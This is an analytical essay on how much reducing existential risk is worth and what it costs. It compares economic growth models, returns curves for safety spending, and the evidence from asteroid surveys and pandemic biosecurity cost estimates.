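Economic growth gives a more precise reason to expect safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their welfare, and they have more to lose by dying. Both changes give them reason to spend more on protection. Some economists believe this makes pollution rise and then fall as incomes grow, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve.

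In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) applied the idea to human survival. In his model, society divides its workers between producing consumption goods, *C*, and safety, *H*. The risk at any time is proportional to *C*^ε × *H*^(−β), so a 1% rise in consumption raises the risk by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β%. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, and ε isn't much larger than β, a society that divides its resources optimally drives the risk towards zero fast enough to have a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable if consumption adds a lot of risk and safety research has steeply diminishing returns.

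Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has several doubts. He thinks the main dangers come from new technology, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and have little to do with consumption as such. Safety research can also be dangerous. Full protection against asteroids would require a way to deflect them, but Ord and others oppose developing one, because people using the same technology for mining or war could send an asteroid towards Earth. Thorstad also doubts that societies will divide their resources in the best way. Safety from extinction benefits every country, so each prefers to let others pay, and most of the benefit goes to people who can't yet vote.

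Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* and believe the new version withstands Thorstad's criticism. Technology, *A*, now sets the most that society could consume, and society consumes a share *x* of that. It gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning profitable but dangerous activities. The risk is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, so better technology increases the risk unless society consumes a smaller share.

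Early on, society is poor and extra consumption is very valuable, so the best policy is to consume everything and let the risk rise. Later it becomes worthwhile to give up a growing share of consumption to reduce the risk, which starts to fall. How far and how fast it falls depends on γ, the rate at which the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. If γ is above 1, humanity has a positive chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls towards zero but too slowly to avoid a catastrophe forever, and if γ is below 1, the risk levels off above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from economic research. The result holds at any discount rate, so the planner who sets the policy need not care much about the distant future.

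In their illustration, the risk is about 0.1% a year today, peaks in roughly 25 years and then declines. The chance of never having a man-made existential catastrophe from today on is about 65%. The illustration isn't a forecast. They took the present risk from Stern and chose several other numbers partly to make the curve easy to see.

The decline in this illustration is also slow. Under their formula, the risk falls in the long run by about 0.4% a year, so it takes some 170 years to halve and more than a thousand years to fall from 10% a century to 0.1%. That is a long time of perils by the standards of Thorstad's table. The future can still be very long because the risk never stops falling, whereas in Thorstad's model it levels off and humanity eventually dies out. The risk for the coming century is roughly 13%, and cutting it by a tenth would raise the 65% chance by about one percentage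 point.

The new model resolves Thorstad's first doubt, since technology now drives the risk directly. His worry about dangerous safety research still applies in another form. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, which means a society could always lower the risk by holding consumption at its present level and putting all further growth into safety. If β were no larger than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to nothing. Nobody can determine from the algebra which is true, because the answer depends on how well protection works against technologies that haven't been invented yet.

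They also still assume the best possible policy, and acknowledge that a bad enough policy failure could overturn their results. Wealth makes safety easier to afford, but a commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the original model, objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is more encouraging, reporting that models in which societies increasingly put safety before growth seem consistent with the data. But the data come from dangers that societies have lived through and could learn from. Climate change may be a better guide to dangers shared by the whole world. Thorstad thinks the same economic forces are too slow to prevent serious environmental damage, though they may be enough to prevent extreme warming that could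 end civilisation.

If growth does bring safety, slowing it could be a mistake. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what would happen if the world returned to its condition in 1924. The risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would probably end in disaster. Similarly, stopping all progress today would leave us with the present risk forever. This reasoning applies when the danger comes from having certain technologies. If it comes from discovering them, stopping is the safest course, and faster discovery can raise or lower the total risk. The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

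### When nobody knows the later risk

Carl Shulman, a catastrophic risk researcher, thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a very safe state within a few centuries. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to defeat biological threats, and local production to let economies regrow after a disaster. He also expects that rich countries not involved in a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter, and that AI systems could enforce treaties for as long as anyone wanted. He thinks the world will probably pass through a series of unstable arrangements until it reaches one that lasts.

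A defender of astronomical value doesn't need to be sure of any of these guesses about technologies, which might bring dangers of their own. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and an equal chance that it drops to 0.1% after two centuries. A 10% relative cut today is then worth about 8*v*, halfway between 0.1*v* and 16*v*. If the chance of the drop is only 10%, the cut is worth 1.7*v*, and even at 1% it is worth 0.26*v*, more than double its value under constant risk. Thorstad's doubts about the arguments for safety would bring the value back to about 0.1*v* only if they amounted to near-certainty that safety won't come.

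Shulman supports this with a result from the economist Martin Weitzman. If the right discount rate is uncertain, the average weight on the very distant future depends almost entirely on the lowest rate that might be right, because higher rates shrink distant benefits to almost nothing. A constant risk of extinction works like a discount rate, so the average chance of surviving into the very distant future depends almost entirely on the lowest risk that might be right.

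Suppose the risk per century is either always 20% or always 0.1%, with equal probability. The average risk this century is about 10%. People who are still alive after ten centuries should put it at about 2%, and after twenty centuries at about 0.3%. Their estimate falls, even though the actual risk hasn't changed, because surviving has taught them that they probably live in the safer kind of world.

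This is why a single best guess undervalued the future with Stern's and Ng's figures. But correcting for this can lead to an overestimate of the gain from reducing risk. With risks of 20% and 0.1%, a 10% relative cut in the average risk removes about one percentage point. Surviving this century is worth 5*v* if the risk is 20% and 1,000*v* if it is 0.1%, so about 500*v* on average. Multiplying that average by the one-point reduction gives an inflated gain of about 5*v*.

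The correct answer is 0.1*v*. Nearly all the risk reduction happens in the dangerous world, where humanity will soon die out anyway, while nearly all the future value is in the safe world, where there was hardly any risk to remove. Multiplying the averages wrongly combines the risk reduction in one world with the value of the future in the other. Weitzman's argument therefore supports large gains from a relative cut only if there is a real chance that, in the same world, the risk is high now and will be low later. Shulman's mechanisms, unlike the averaging, are reasons to think there is such a chance.

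There is a little historical evidence on whether the danger will last. Our species has survived for around 3,000 centuries, which would have been almost impossible at a risk of 20% a century. Anyone who accepts such a high estimate today must therefore believe that the risk has already jumped once. If large jumps are rare, the most natural guess may be that the risk will stay where it is. A later fall is more plausible if people will eventually run out of dangerous things to discover.

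### More than one dangerous period

Humanity might also survive one dangerous period and then face another. *How bad would human extinction be?*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers 20 combinations of how the risk might change and how the value of a century might grow. In some of them the risk declines steadily, while in others humanity passes through several "great filters", periods of unusually high risk separated by calmer times. A time of perils is the case with one filter. Rethink Priorities considers the version with an unspecified number of filters more plausible because it is more general.

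Later filters can greatly reduce the value of surviving the first. If each filter lasts two centuries, with a 20% risk per century, humanity has a 64% chance of passing it, so every additional filter removes about a third of the value that lies beyond it. With five filters in all, a 10% relative cut in risk today would be worth only about a sixth as much as with one. For someone who expects AI, engineered pandemics and then further inventions to be dangerous in turn, the danger is effectively long, even if each episode is short.

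Because the cumulative value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 scenarios, Rethink Priorities infers that a tiny credence in any one of them won't dominate the rest. That seems too reassuring, because a finite value can still be enormous. In Thorstad's table, a 10% relative cut in risk is worth 160*v* if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%. A 1% credence in that case contributes 1.6*v* to the expected value, sixteen times as much as a 99% credence that the risk stays at 20% for ever.

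Rethink Priorities also finds that a cut in risk must last a relatively long time to have great value, which may be implausible, and that extending a cut helps most when it would otherwise be brief. If the danger is temporary, this requirement is less severe, because the protection has to last only until the danger ends. If the risk is 20% per century for five centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, a 10% relative cut is worth 8.3*v* if it lasts one century and about 43*v* if it lasts all five. Institutions that survive for five hundred years are rare, but they exist, and the case doesn't require one that lasts a million years.

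### Does preventing extinction now secure a long future?

Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of charities, questions a step that all these calculations share. Preventing extinction in the next few decades makes the worst futures less likely, but Grilo thinks it mostly replaces them with futures that are only slightly better. For example, preventing extinction in 2049 gains almost nothing if the last human dies in 2050. He compares assuming otherwise to assuming that a lost pen is as likely to be millions of kilometres away as somewhere in the house. He also observes that the measurable effects of ordinary charitable work fade within decades or centuries, and sees no good evidence that work on extinction risk is different.

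One reply to Grilo uses the example of a healthy young person stranded on an island, whose only chance of survival is a dangerous week-long journey by raft. If she survives the week, she will probably live for decades, so a safer raft adds decades to her expected life even though it protects her for only a week. Whether humanity is in a similar position depends on the dangers it faces, so we can't settle the question with a general expectation that effects fade.

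In Thorstad's model, the long-term effect of prevention depends heavily on whether the danger is temporary. If the risk stays at 20% per century permanently, a humanity that survives this century has about a one in 70,000 chance of lasting another fifty centuries. Grilo is then right that prevention mostly leads to futures that end soon. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1% per century, the survivors have about a 29% chance of lasting another thousand centuries, so prevention makes a very long future noticeably more likely. His objection therefore rests mostly on doubt that the danger will end soon.

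But supporters of prevention can't assume the more favourable case for every measure. The way people avoid extinction may affect what comes later. The stranded woman could instead wait two months for a ship that is sure to find her, but the damage to her health would take years off her life. Similarly, a world government that prevented extinction by freezing technology for ever might also rule out the best futures. The fading of effects that Grilo describes is a serious problem for measures that only postpone a danger. Diplomats who stop a crisis from becoming a nuclear war leave the weapons in place for the next crisis, so the value of their work depends on whether anybody removes the danger before a later crisis leads to war.

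## Does risk get harder to reduce as it falls?

The models so far estimate the value of a cut of a given size, such as a tenth of this century's risk. A donor also needs to know what the cut costs, which may depend on how much risk there is. In Ord's constant-risk model, halving this century's risk is worth the same whether it starts at 20% or 2%. If halving the 20% risk costs ten times as much, halving the 2% risk gives ten times as much value per dollar.

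People have opposite intuitions about whether risk gets harder to reduce as it falls. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad allows that halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk. But Ord expects the last few percentage points to be the hardest to remove, and a commenter on the essay *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* writes that the marginal cost presumably rises as the risk falls.

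Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure risk reduction in percentage points or in halvings. Suppose that every $1 billion halves a risk. Going from 20% to 10% then costs $100 million per percentage point, while going from 2% to 1% costs $1 billion per point. The cost per point has risen tenfold, even though halving the risk has not become any harder.

### One danger over time, or two estimates of it

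The intuitions also concern different comparisons. The commenter seems to be considering a single risk as spending reduces it. People normally use the cheapest measures first, so the next cut will usually cost more than the last. Thorstad is comparing a pessimist with an optimist who disagree about how dangerous the world is now. If the optimist adopts the pessimist's estimate, the world has still spent the same money and has the same measures left to use.

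Whether a higher risk estimate implies greater tractability depends on why the risk is higher. Suppose two risks both started at 20%, and the world has since spent $10 billion on each. One is now 18% and the other 2%, so the first is larger because spending has reduced it less. If the next billion removes the same share of each remaining risk as each earlier billion did, it will reduce the larger risk by about 0.19 percentage points and the smaller by about 0.41.

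A risk can also be at 18% because nobody has tried to reduce it, in which case the cheap measures are still available. Someone who knows only that a risk is high can't tell which explanation is right, and the two have opposite implications for how hard the risk is to reduce.

### Shapes of the returns curve

The next table shows the cost of halving the risk from 10% to 5%, and then to 2.5%, on several returns curves if going from 20% to 10% costs $1 billion.

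| Returns curve | 20% to 10% | 10% to 5% | 5% to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $1bn | $0.5bn | $0.25bn |
| Logistic | $1bn | $0.9bn | $0.9bn |
| Exponential | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Exponential with a floor at 4% | $1bn | $1.8bn | impossible |
| Power law, elasticity 1 | $1bn | $2bn | $4bn |
| Power law, elasticity 0.5 | $1bn | $4bn | $16bn |

If risk falls in a straight line as spending rises, every dollar removes the same number of percentage points until none are left. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of clearing a pile of rubbish from a backyard, where the cost depends on how much there is to haul away. Destroying a stockpile of weapons might work similarly if each weapon carried the same risk.

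On an exponential curve, each billion spent removes the same share of the remaining risk. This would happen if each new safeguard stopped a fixed share of the accidents or attacks that got past the earlier ones. The curve naturally extends Ord's assumption that a given amount of effort reduces risk by a fixed proportion. But it may be optimistic, because threats that get past one safeguard are often hard for any safeguard to stop.

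If risk follows a power law, a 1% rise in total spending always lowers it by β percent, where β is the elasticity of risk. Halving the risk requires multiplying total spending by 2^(1/β), so each halving costs 2^(1/β) times as much as the one before. If β is 1, the cost doubles each time, and if β is 0.5, it quadruples.

Cotton-Barratt offers a mechanism that could produce a power law, though he applies it to manufacturing costs, which tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time output of a product doubles. His explanation is that each doubling of effort yields about as many new breakthroughs as the last, and that their effects multiply, so two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost on their own cut it to a quarter together. If safety research works the same way, and each doubling of spending brings a breakthrough that removes 30% of the remaining risk, then β is about 0.5 and each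 halving of the risk costs nearly four times as much as the one before.

Halving humanity's total risk can become more expensive even if the cost of halving each individual danger stays the same. Suppose two dangers each contribute ten percentage points to a total risk of about 20%. One halves with every $1 billion spent on it, and the other with every $10 billion. A sensible funder starts with the one that is cheaper to reduce, and the first halving of the total costs about $4.8 billion. By then most of the remaining risk comes from the other danger, and each later halving of the total costs $11 billion, because the funder has to halve both.

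The logistic curve comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue about a company building trading drones, he suggests that effort multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. One character puts the odds against the drones being secure at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, a fivefold gain that still leaves almost no chance of success. The same gain would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%.

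If the risk of extinction behaves like this, effort removes the most probability when the risk is near 50%. Going from 80% to 40% takes more than twice as much effort as going from 20% to 10%, so Thorstad's intuition is right for very high risks. Below about 20%, the curve is almost exponential. Yudkowsky offers the curve as a rule of thumb about projects and has no data on catastrophes, but it does pose a problem for extreme pessimists, because someone who thinks extinction is 99.9% likely needs a far more powerful intervention to save the same expected number of lives than someone who thinks it is 50% likely.

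A floor is a level of risk that no amount of spending can get below. Thorstad gives the example of asteroids, since nobody can yet deflect a large one. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) models the risk from AI with an exponential curve that has a floor. Near a floor, further spending achieves almost nothing, and someone who had seen only the early, productive part of the curve could easily miss this. New technology might lower the floor.

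Some problems have a spending threshold below which money achieves nothing. A commenter on Kwa's essay gives the example of finding and distributing a COVID-19 vaccine. Raising the total budget from $1 million to $2 million would not have paid for vaccinating billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance of success. Early spending can still be valuable if it attracts the rest of the money, but the commenter doubts that this mattered for COVID-19, since governments were obviously going to spend far more than $2 million anyway.

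### Problems of unknown difficulty

Funders often don't know where a threshold is. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that this ignorance makes the expected returns quite predictable. He means problems that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop is different, because anyone can estimate the cost from the price of one laptop.

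In his model, a problem has a difficulty, *D*. Nothing happens until total spending reaches *D*, and then the problem is completely solved. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of *D* should spread their belief fairly evenly across the orders of magnitude that seem possible. As a rough test of such ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range should get more than a 30% probability. If *D* could plausibly lie anywhere from *x* to *y*, then:

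chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* = log(*z* ÷ *x*) ÷ log(*y* ÷ *x*)

Suppose solving a problem could cost anything from $100 million to $1 trillion, with a 25% chance that the cost falls in each of the four tenfold ranges between them. Each doubling of spending then has about a 7.5% chance of solving the problem. Economists would call these logarithmic returns. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion is as likely to solve the problem as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, although it costs a hundredth as much.

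Failure also provides information. If the world has spent $1 billion without success, the lowest tenfold range of possible costs is ruled out, and the chance that the next doubling works rises to 10%. But the value of a fixed sum still falls as total spending grows. Another $100 million has about a 1.4% chance of solving the problem after $1 billion has failed, but only about a 0.2% chance after $10 billion has failed.

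Cotton-Barratt lists cases where the argument fails. A solution may need a large, predictable amount of routine work besides the unknown part, so small budgets have no chance. A slow method may be certain to work at a known price, which concentrates the probability of success around that price. People can often tell that they aren't close to a solution, as with fusion, where nobody now thinks another $100 will produce a reactor. If the problem might be impossible, he would multiply the value of working on it by the probability that it can be solved.

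His argument concerns expected returns before anyone knows how hard a problem is. Cotton-Barratt argues separately that progress across a whole research field should also be roughly logarithmic, because people solve the easiest and most valuable problems first. He points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly level despite exponentially growing resources. He expects higher returns when a field is new and lower returns when it is nearly exhausted. One study he cites found that the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors in new fields, but only logarithmically in mature ones. This modestly supports funding neglected fields, though he doubts that the number of leading contributors is a good measure of progress.

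As *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains, the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework fits any returns curve, and returns are logarithmic only if importance and tractability stay constant as spending grows. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* adds that progress may approach a limit if some lines of inquiry are many orders of magnitude more promising than others. Such progress would look much like logarithmic progress over a wide range of effort, so good progress so far wouldn't rule out a floor on risk.

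Under the all-or-nothing model, suppose a danger adds a constant existential risk of 20% a century until somebody solves it, with the same range of possible costs as before. Before any work starts, the donor would expect the first $10 billion to halve the risk to 10%. But that 10% is an average of two equally likely outcomes, in which the risk is either still 20% or gone. More money helps only if the risk is still 20%, so it never buys a cut from 10% to 5%, and the donor shouldn't value it as though it did.

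### How much does tractability vary between problems?

Kwa uses logarithmic returns to limit how much problems can differ in tractability. He imagines someone who agrees that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B but replies that A might be 100 times less tractable. That difference in size is realistic for existential risks. Kwa contrasts Ord's rough estimate of 0.1% for nuclear war over a century with the roughly 30% that many AI safety researchers give for advanced AI.

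Kwa measures tractability by the share of a problem we should expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it, and he takes 10% as a baseline. One doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than that, but funders rarely come across an important problem that easy. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance of success. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. With a thousand times the resources, he would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. So most problems lie within a factor of ten of the baseline, which is a hundredfold range.

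The upper limit is almost a matter of arithmetic, since nobody can solve more than 100% of a problem. The lower limit is a judgement about which problems are worth considering. Kwa excludes problems that may be physically impossible to solve and problems that nobody has a plan for solving. Teleportation is an example of both. He also excludes problems whose returns are far from logarithmic. An existential risk could fall into any of these groups. For example, there may well be no plan for addressing a danger from technology that hasn't been invented yet.

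Commenters argued about the lower limit using the example of a school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without success. Kwa thought the student should usually put the chance of solving it in another 100 hours above 1%, because some trick might turn up. Another commenter thought a lower figure was reasonable if the student had tried everything they knew and couldn't learn anything new. Kwa then decided that some kinds of problem do fall below 1%. For extinction risks, the chance of further progress depends largely on whether researchers can keep learning new methods.

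Very neglected problems may also be exceptions. A commenter who had studied adaptation to extreme heat for a philanthropic competition couldn't find any organisations working on it for a donor to fund. Doubling a tiny budget achieves little if nobody can spend it. Money could create such organisations over time, but the returns on the first few million dollars probably wouldn't be logarithmic.

Kwa's range applies to the effect of a percentage increase in resources. The effect of an extra dollar can vary far more, because it also depends on how much the world already spends on the problem.

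### Combining cost with value

A simple formula can cover several of these possibilities. Suppose an extra dollar lowers the risk, *r*, by *k* × *r*ᵃ, where *k* is a constant and *a* describes how the effect depends on the level of risk. If *a* is 0, a dollar removes the same number of percentage points at any risk. If *a* is 1, it removes the same share of the risk. If *a* is 2, it removes a larger share when the risk is higher.

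On a single returns curve, each halving of the risk costs 2^(*a*−1) times as much as the one before. On the straight line, each halving costs half as much as the one before, so *a* is 0. On the exponential curve, every halving costs the same, so *a* is 1. For the power law, *a* is 1 + 1/β, which is 2 if the elasticity β is 1.

The value of an extra dollar is the cut in risk it buys multiplied by the value of each percentage point cut. In Ord's constant-risk model, the value of removing a point from this century's risk only is proportional to 1 ÷ *r*, so the dollar's value varies as *r*^(*a*−1). The value of removing a point permanently is proportional to 1 ÷ *r*², so the dollar's value varies as *r*^(*a*−2). If this is the only dangerous century, the value of surviving it doesn't depend on the current risk, and the dollar's value varies as *r*ᵃ.

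The next table compares the value of an extra dollar when risk is 20% with its value when risk is 0.2%. The figures were calculated for this report from these formulas and are not results published by Ord, Sittler or Thorstad.

| Effect of an extra dollar | Cut in this century, constant risk | Small permanent cut, constant risk | Cut in this century, safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of points (*a* = 0) | 100 times lower | 10,000 times lower | the same |
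| Same share of the risk (*a* = 1) | the same | 100 times lower | 100 times higher |
| Larger share at higher risk (*a* = 2) | 100 times higher | the same | 10,000 times higher |

The assumption about tractability matters as much as the assumption about future risk. Moving down one row multiplies the relative value of the high-risk case by 100, and so does moving from constant risk to safety after this century. Someone who expects risk to stay constant can still think that higher risk makes mitigation more valuable, if a dollar removes a larger share of the risk when the risk is higher.

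If the danger lasts five centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, a fixed relative cut now is still worth about 41 times as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 0.2%, compared with 100 times if safety arrives immediately. Growth in value makes cuts worth relatively more when the risk is low. With linear growth, the figures in the first column become those in the second.

The right row depends on the comparison, because an exponent that fits one danger over time may not fit two estimates of the same danger. On a power law with an elasticity of 1, spending enough to bring a risk from 20% to 0.2% moves the world along a curve with an *a* of 2. But if somebody revises an estimate from 0.2% to 20% while past spending and the elasticity stay the same, a 1% increase in spending still removes 1% of the risk, so the right *a* is 1. Using 2 would exaggerate the value of working on the higher risk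 a hundredfold.

Kwa's range gives a rough idea of how far *a* could depart from 1 when two risks have equal funding. The figures in the top row hold only if the 0.2% risk is 100 times more tractable in relative terms than the 20% risk, and those in the bottom row only if it is 100 times less tractable. Both cases are at the very edge of his range, with one risk among the easiest problems and the other among the hardest. If Kwa is right, most pairs of risks lie in between, and the middle row is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else about them.

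### Do successive halvings become better buys?

*Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* argues that lowering risk in later centuries matters more than lowering it in this one, partly because halving a risk becomes more valuable as the risk falls. If the risk is 50% a century, humanity lasts two centuries on average. Halving the risk raises the average to four centuries, and halving it again gives eight. (Sittler counts only completed centuries, which gives one, three and seven, but the gains are the same.) The commenter who expected marginal costs to rise was replying to this argument.

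The essay's claim is about value and the reply is about cost, so both can be correct. If a cut in risk is permanent, each halving adds twice as many centuries as the one before, so it is more cost-effective than the one before only if it costs less than twice as much. The next table gives the expected centuries gained per billion dollars if the first halving costs $1 billion.

| Cost of each halving | 50% to 25% | 25% to 12.5% | 12.5% to 6.25% |
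|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Twice the last | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four times the last | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Rising costs alone therefore don't refute the claim. On a power law, successive halvings of risk become more cost-effective if the elasticity of risk is above 1 and less cost-effective if it is below 1. On an exponential curve with a floor, they become more cost-effective at first and then less so. The value of an extra dollar peaks when the risk is twice the floor. If the floor were Ord's estimate of natural risk, one in 10,000 a century, the value of an extra dollar spent on permanent cuts would keep rising until the risk fell to one in 5,000 a century.

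In the discussion, the essay's author agreed that halving a risk probably gets harder as the risk falls. Another commenter had suggested that cutting a risk by a fixed proportion might cost the same anywhere between 1% and 10% but become very difficult below that. Rising difficulty would reverse the essay's conclusion only if the cost at least doubled with each halving, and nobody in the discussion offered evidence on how fast it rises.

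The calculation also assumes that the donor pays once for permanent protection. If protection instead requires an institution that needs the same budget every century, lowering the risk makes humanity last longer, so the institution must be funded for longer. The expected total cost then grows at least as fast as the number of centuries gained, and later halvings of the risk have no advantage over earlier ones.

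When cuts are confined to this century, the first halving of its risk adds half a century to humanity's expected future, the next adds a quarter and the one after that an eighth, because later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The pattern of two, four and eight centuries therefore doesn't apply. Each halving is a better buy than the last only if it costs less than half as much. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that low risk doesn't make relative cuts confined to one century more valuable. It then argues for waiting because invested money grows, a separate argument from the one about low risk. Commenters pointed out that a catastrophe in the meantime would also destroy the investments.

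Some of the dispute comes from confusing risk per century with total risk over all time. One commenter notes that halving a total risk of 10% raises the expected value of the future by about 5%, while halving a total risk of 1% raises it by much less. Successive halvings of total risk add less and less value because the value of surviving is fixed, but successive halvings of a constant risk per century add more and more because each one extends the expected future.

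Another commenter objects to assuming a constant risk at all. At 50% a century, humanity's chance of surviving a million years would be about 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰, and the commenter thinks nobody should be that certain of doom. The commenter suggests Ord's estimates instead, which put the risk at one in six this century and one in six for the rest of history. If nearly all the value depends on surviving both risks, halving either one raises the chance of doing so from about 69% to 76%. The choice then depends on which risk is cheaper to halve today, and the essay's author accepts that it is almost certainly this century's.

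The author also considers a different case, which the author doesn't think very likely, where the risk is 10% this century and 90% over all later centuries. Halving this century's risk would raise humanity's chance of long-term success from 9% to 9.5%, while halving the later risk would raise it to 49.5%. The second gain is 81 times as large, so reforms that halved the later risk would be more cost-effective even if they cost eighty times as much. But a donor would have to believe that institutions founded today could halve the danger from technologies that may not exist for centuries. The author sees only a one in three chance that extra work on long-term risk is more cost-effective than extra work on short-term risk.

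## How good is the evidence on what money buys?

Donors need to know how much risk their money would remove. People who estimate this measure some inputs directly, such as the cost of a telescope. They model others, for example by using the record of small disasters to estimate how often a very large one might happen. They stipulate the rest, meaning they pick values that seem reasonable. Nobody has measured a change in the risk of human extinction, so every complete estimate depends on modelled or stipulated inputs, some more heavily than others.

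### Searching for asteroids

The best measurements are of asteroid searches, because astronomers can count the asteroids they have found and estimate how many are left. In 1998 Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids more than a kilometre wide, roughly the size at which an impact would be a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or about 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA now counts 874 and estimates that 50 remain undiscovered, so the search is about 95% complete.

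NASA's Spaceguard Survey was also cheap, costing $71 million up to 2012 according to *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). By then it had tracked over 90% of asteroids at least a kilometre wide and, across more than 99% of the sky, all those at least ten kilometres wide.

Finding smaller asteroids has cost much more. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By 2014 NASA had found only 10%, although its detection budget had risen from $4 million to $40 million, as Stars and Stripes (2022) reports. It has now found 11,373, and an estimated 14,000 remain. NASA hopes to complete the search with a space telescope, NEO Surveyor. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), funding constraints raised the telescope's estimated cost from $1 billion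 to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028. It will then need to operate for 10 to 12 years. Difficulty is only part of the reason the search is late, since the National Academies found that Congress had failed to provide specific funding for it.

Rough arithmetic gives a similar cost per asteroid for both searches. Spaceguard paid about $110,000 for each new large asteroid found up to 2012, and NEO Surveyor would pay about $140,000 for each smaller one still needed to reach 90% detection. The total cost is over twenty times higher for the smaller asteroids because there are many more of them. But a 140-metre asteroid could destroy a city but not humanity, so the extra money buys almost no protection against extinction.

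Greaves and MacAskill had to assume two numbers to estimate from Spaceguard's results how much it reduced extinction risk. They assumed that a ten-kilometre asteroid would have a 1% chance of killing everyone. They also assumed that if astronomers found one heading for Earth, efforts to deflect it and prepare for the impact would lower that risk by 5% in relative terms. On these assumptions, the $71 million reduced extinction risk by about one in 2.8 billion.

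The 5% matters because finding an asteroid doesn't change its path. Greaves and MacAskill give figures that imply the chance of an impact by a ten-kilometre asteroid in a century was about one in 1.4 million before the survey, and they cite an estimate of one in 150 million for the remaining risk. Nearly all of that 99% fall came from learning that asteroids would miss us, which they would have done anyway. The survey would have changed the outcome only if astronomers had found one on a collision course. An estimate of a risk can therefore fall by much more than the spending reduced the risk itself.

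The same case shows diminishing returns unusually clearly. Greaves and MacAskill cite a cost of at most $1.2 billion to find the remaining ten-kilometre asteroids. With their other assumptions unchanged, each dollar spent on this would reduce extinction risk by less than a thousandth as much as each dollar spent on Spaceguard did.

### Pricing protection against pandemics

For biological risks, there is nothing like a count of asteroids. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by making an extinction-level pandemic less likely:

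cost per year of life = *C* ÷ (*N* × *L* × *R*)

*C* is the programme's cost, *N* is the number of such catastrophes expected in a century, *L* is the years of life each would destroy, and *R* is the relative reduction in risk.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated *N* in three ways. One used an informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, where the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one. They call these answers highly subjective.

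Another source, a risk assessment of laboratory research on dangerous viruses, put the yearly chance that an American laboratory accident causes a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied the result by four to include other countries. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they describe as somewhat arbitrary. This gives an extinction risk of 0.00016% to 0.008% a century.

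They also extrapolated from past violence. Earlier research had found that attacks with biological and chemical weapons follow a power law, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If this pattern holds for much larger attacks, any one attack has about a one in 70,000 chance of killing more than five billion people. With one attack a year, and a one in ten chance that so many deaths lead to extinction, the risk of extinction is 0.014% a century. A similar calculation for wars gives 0.005%. The extrapolation goes far beyond the data. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they cite from 1972 to 2014, only the American anthrax attack of 2001 killed anybody, and it killed five people. But past attacks and wars don't reflect future biotechnology, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the main source of risk.

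The evidence for *R* is weaker still. The World Bank estimated that bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a century of this protection would cost $250 billion. They lowered its effect to 1% for extinction risk, because somebody who wanted to kill everyone would design a disease to defeat medical countermeasures. A lower figure makes sense, but there are no data to support choosing 1% over 0.1% or 5%. The American government expected to spend nearly $13 billion on health security in 2017, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no quantitative assessment of how much this spending had reduced the risk.

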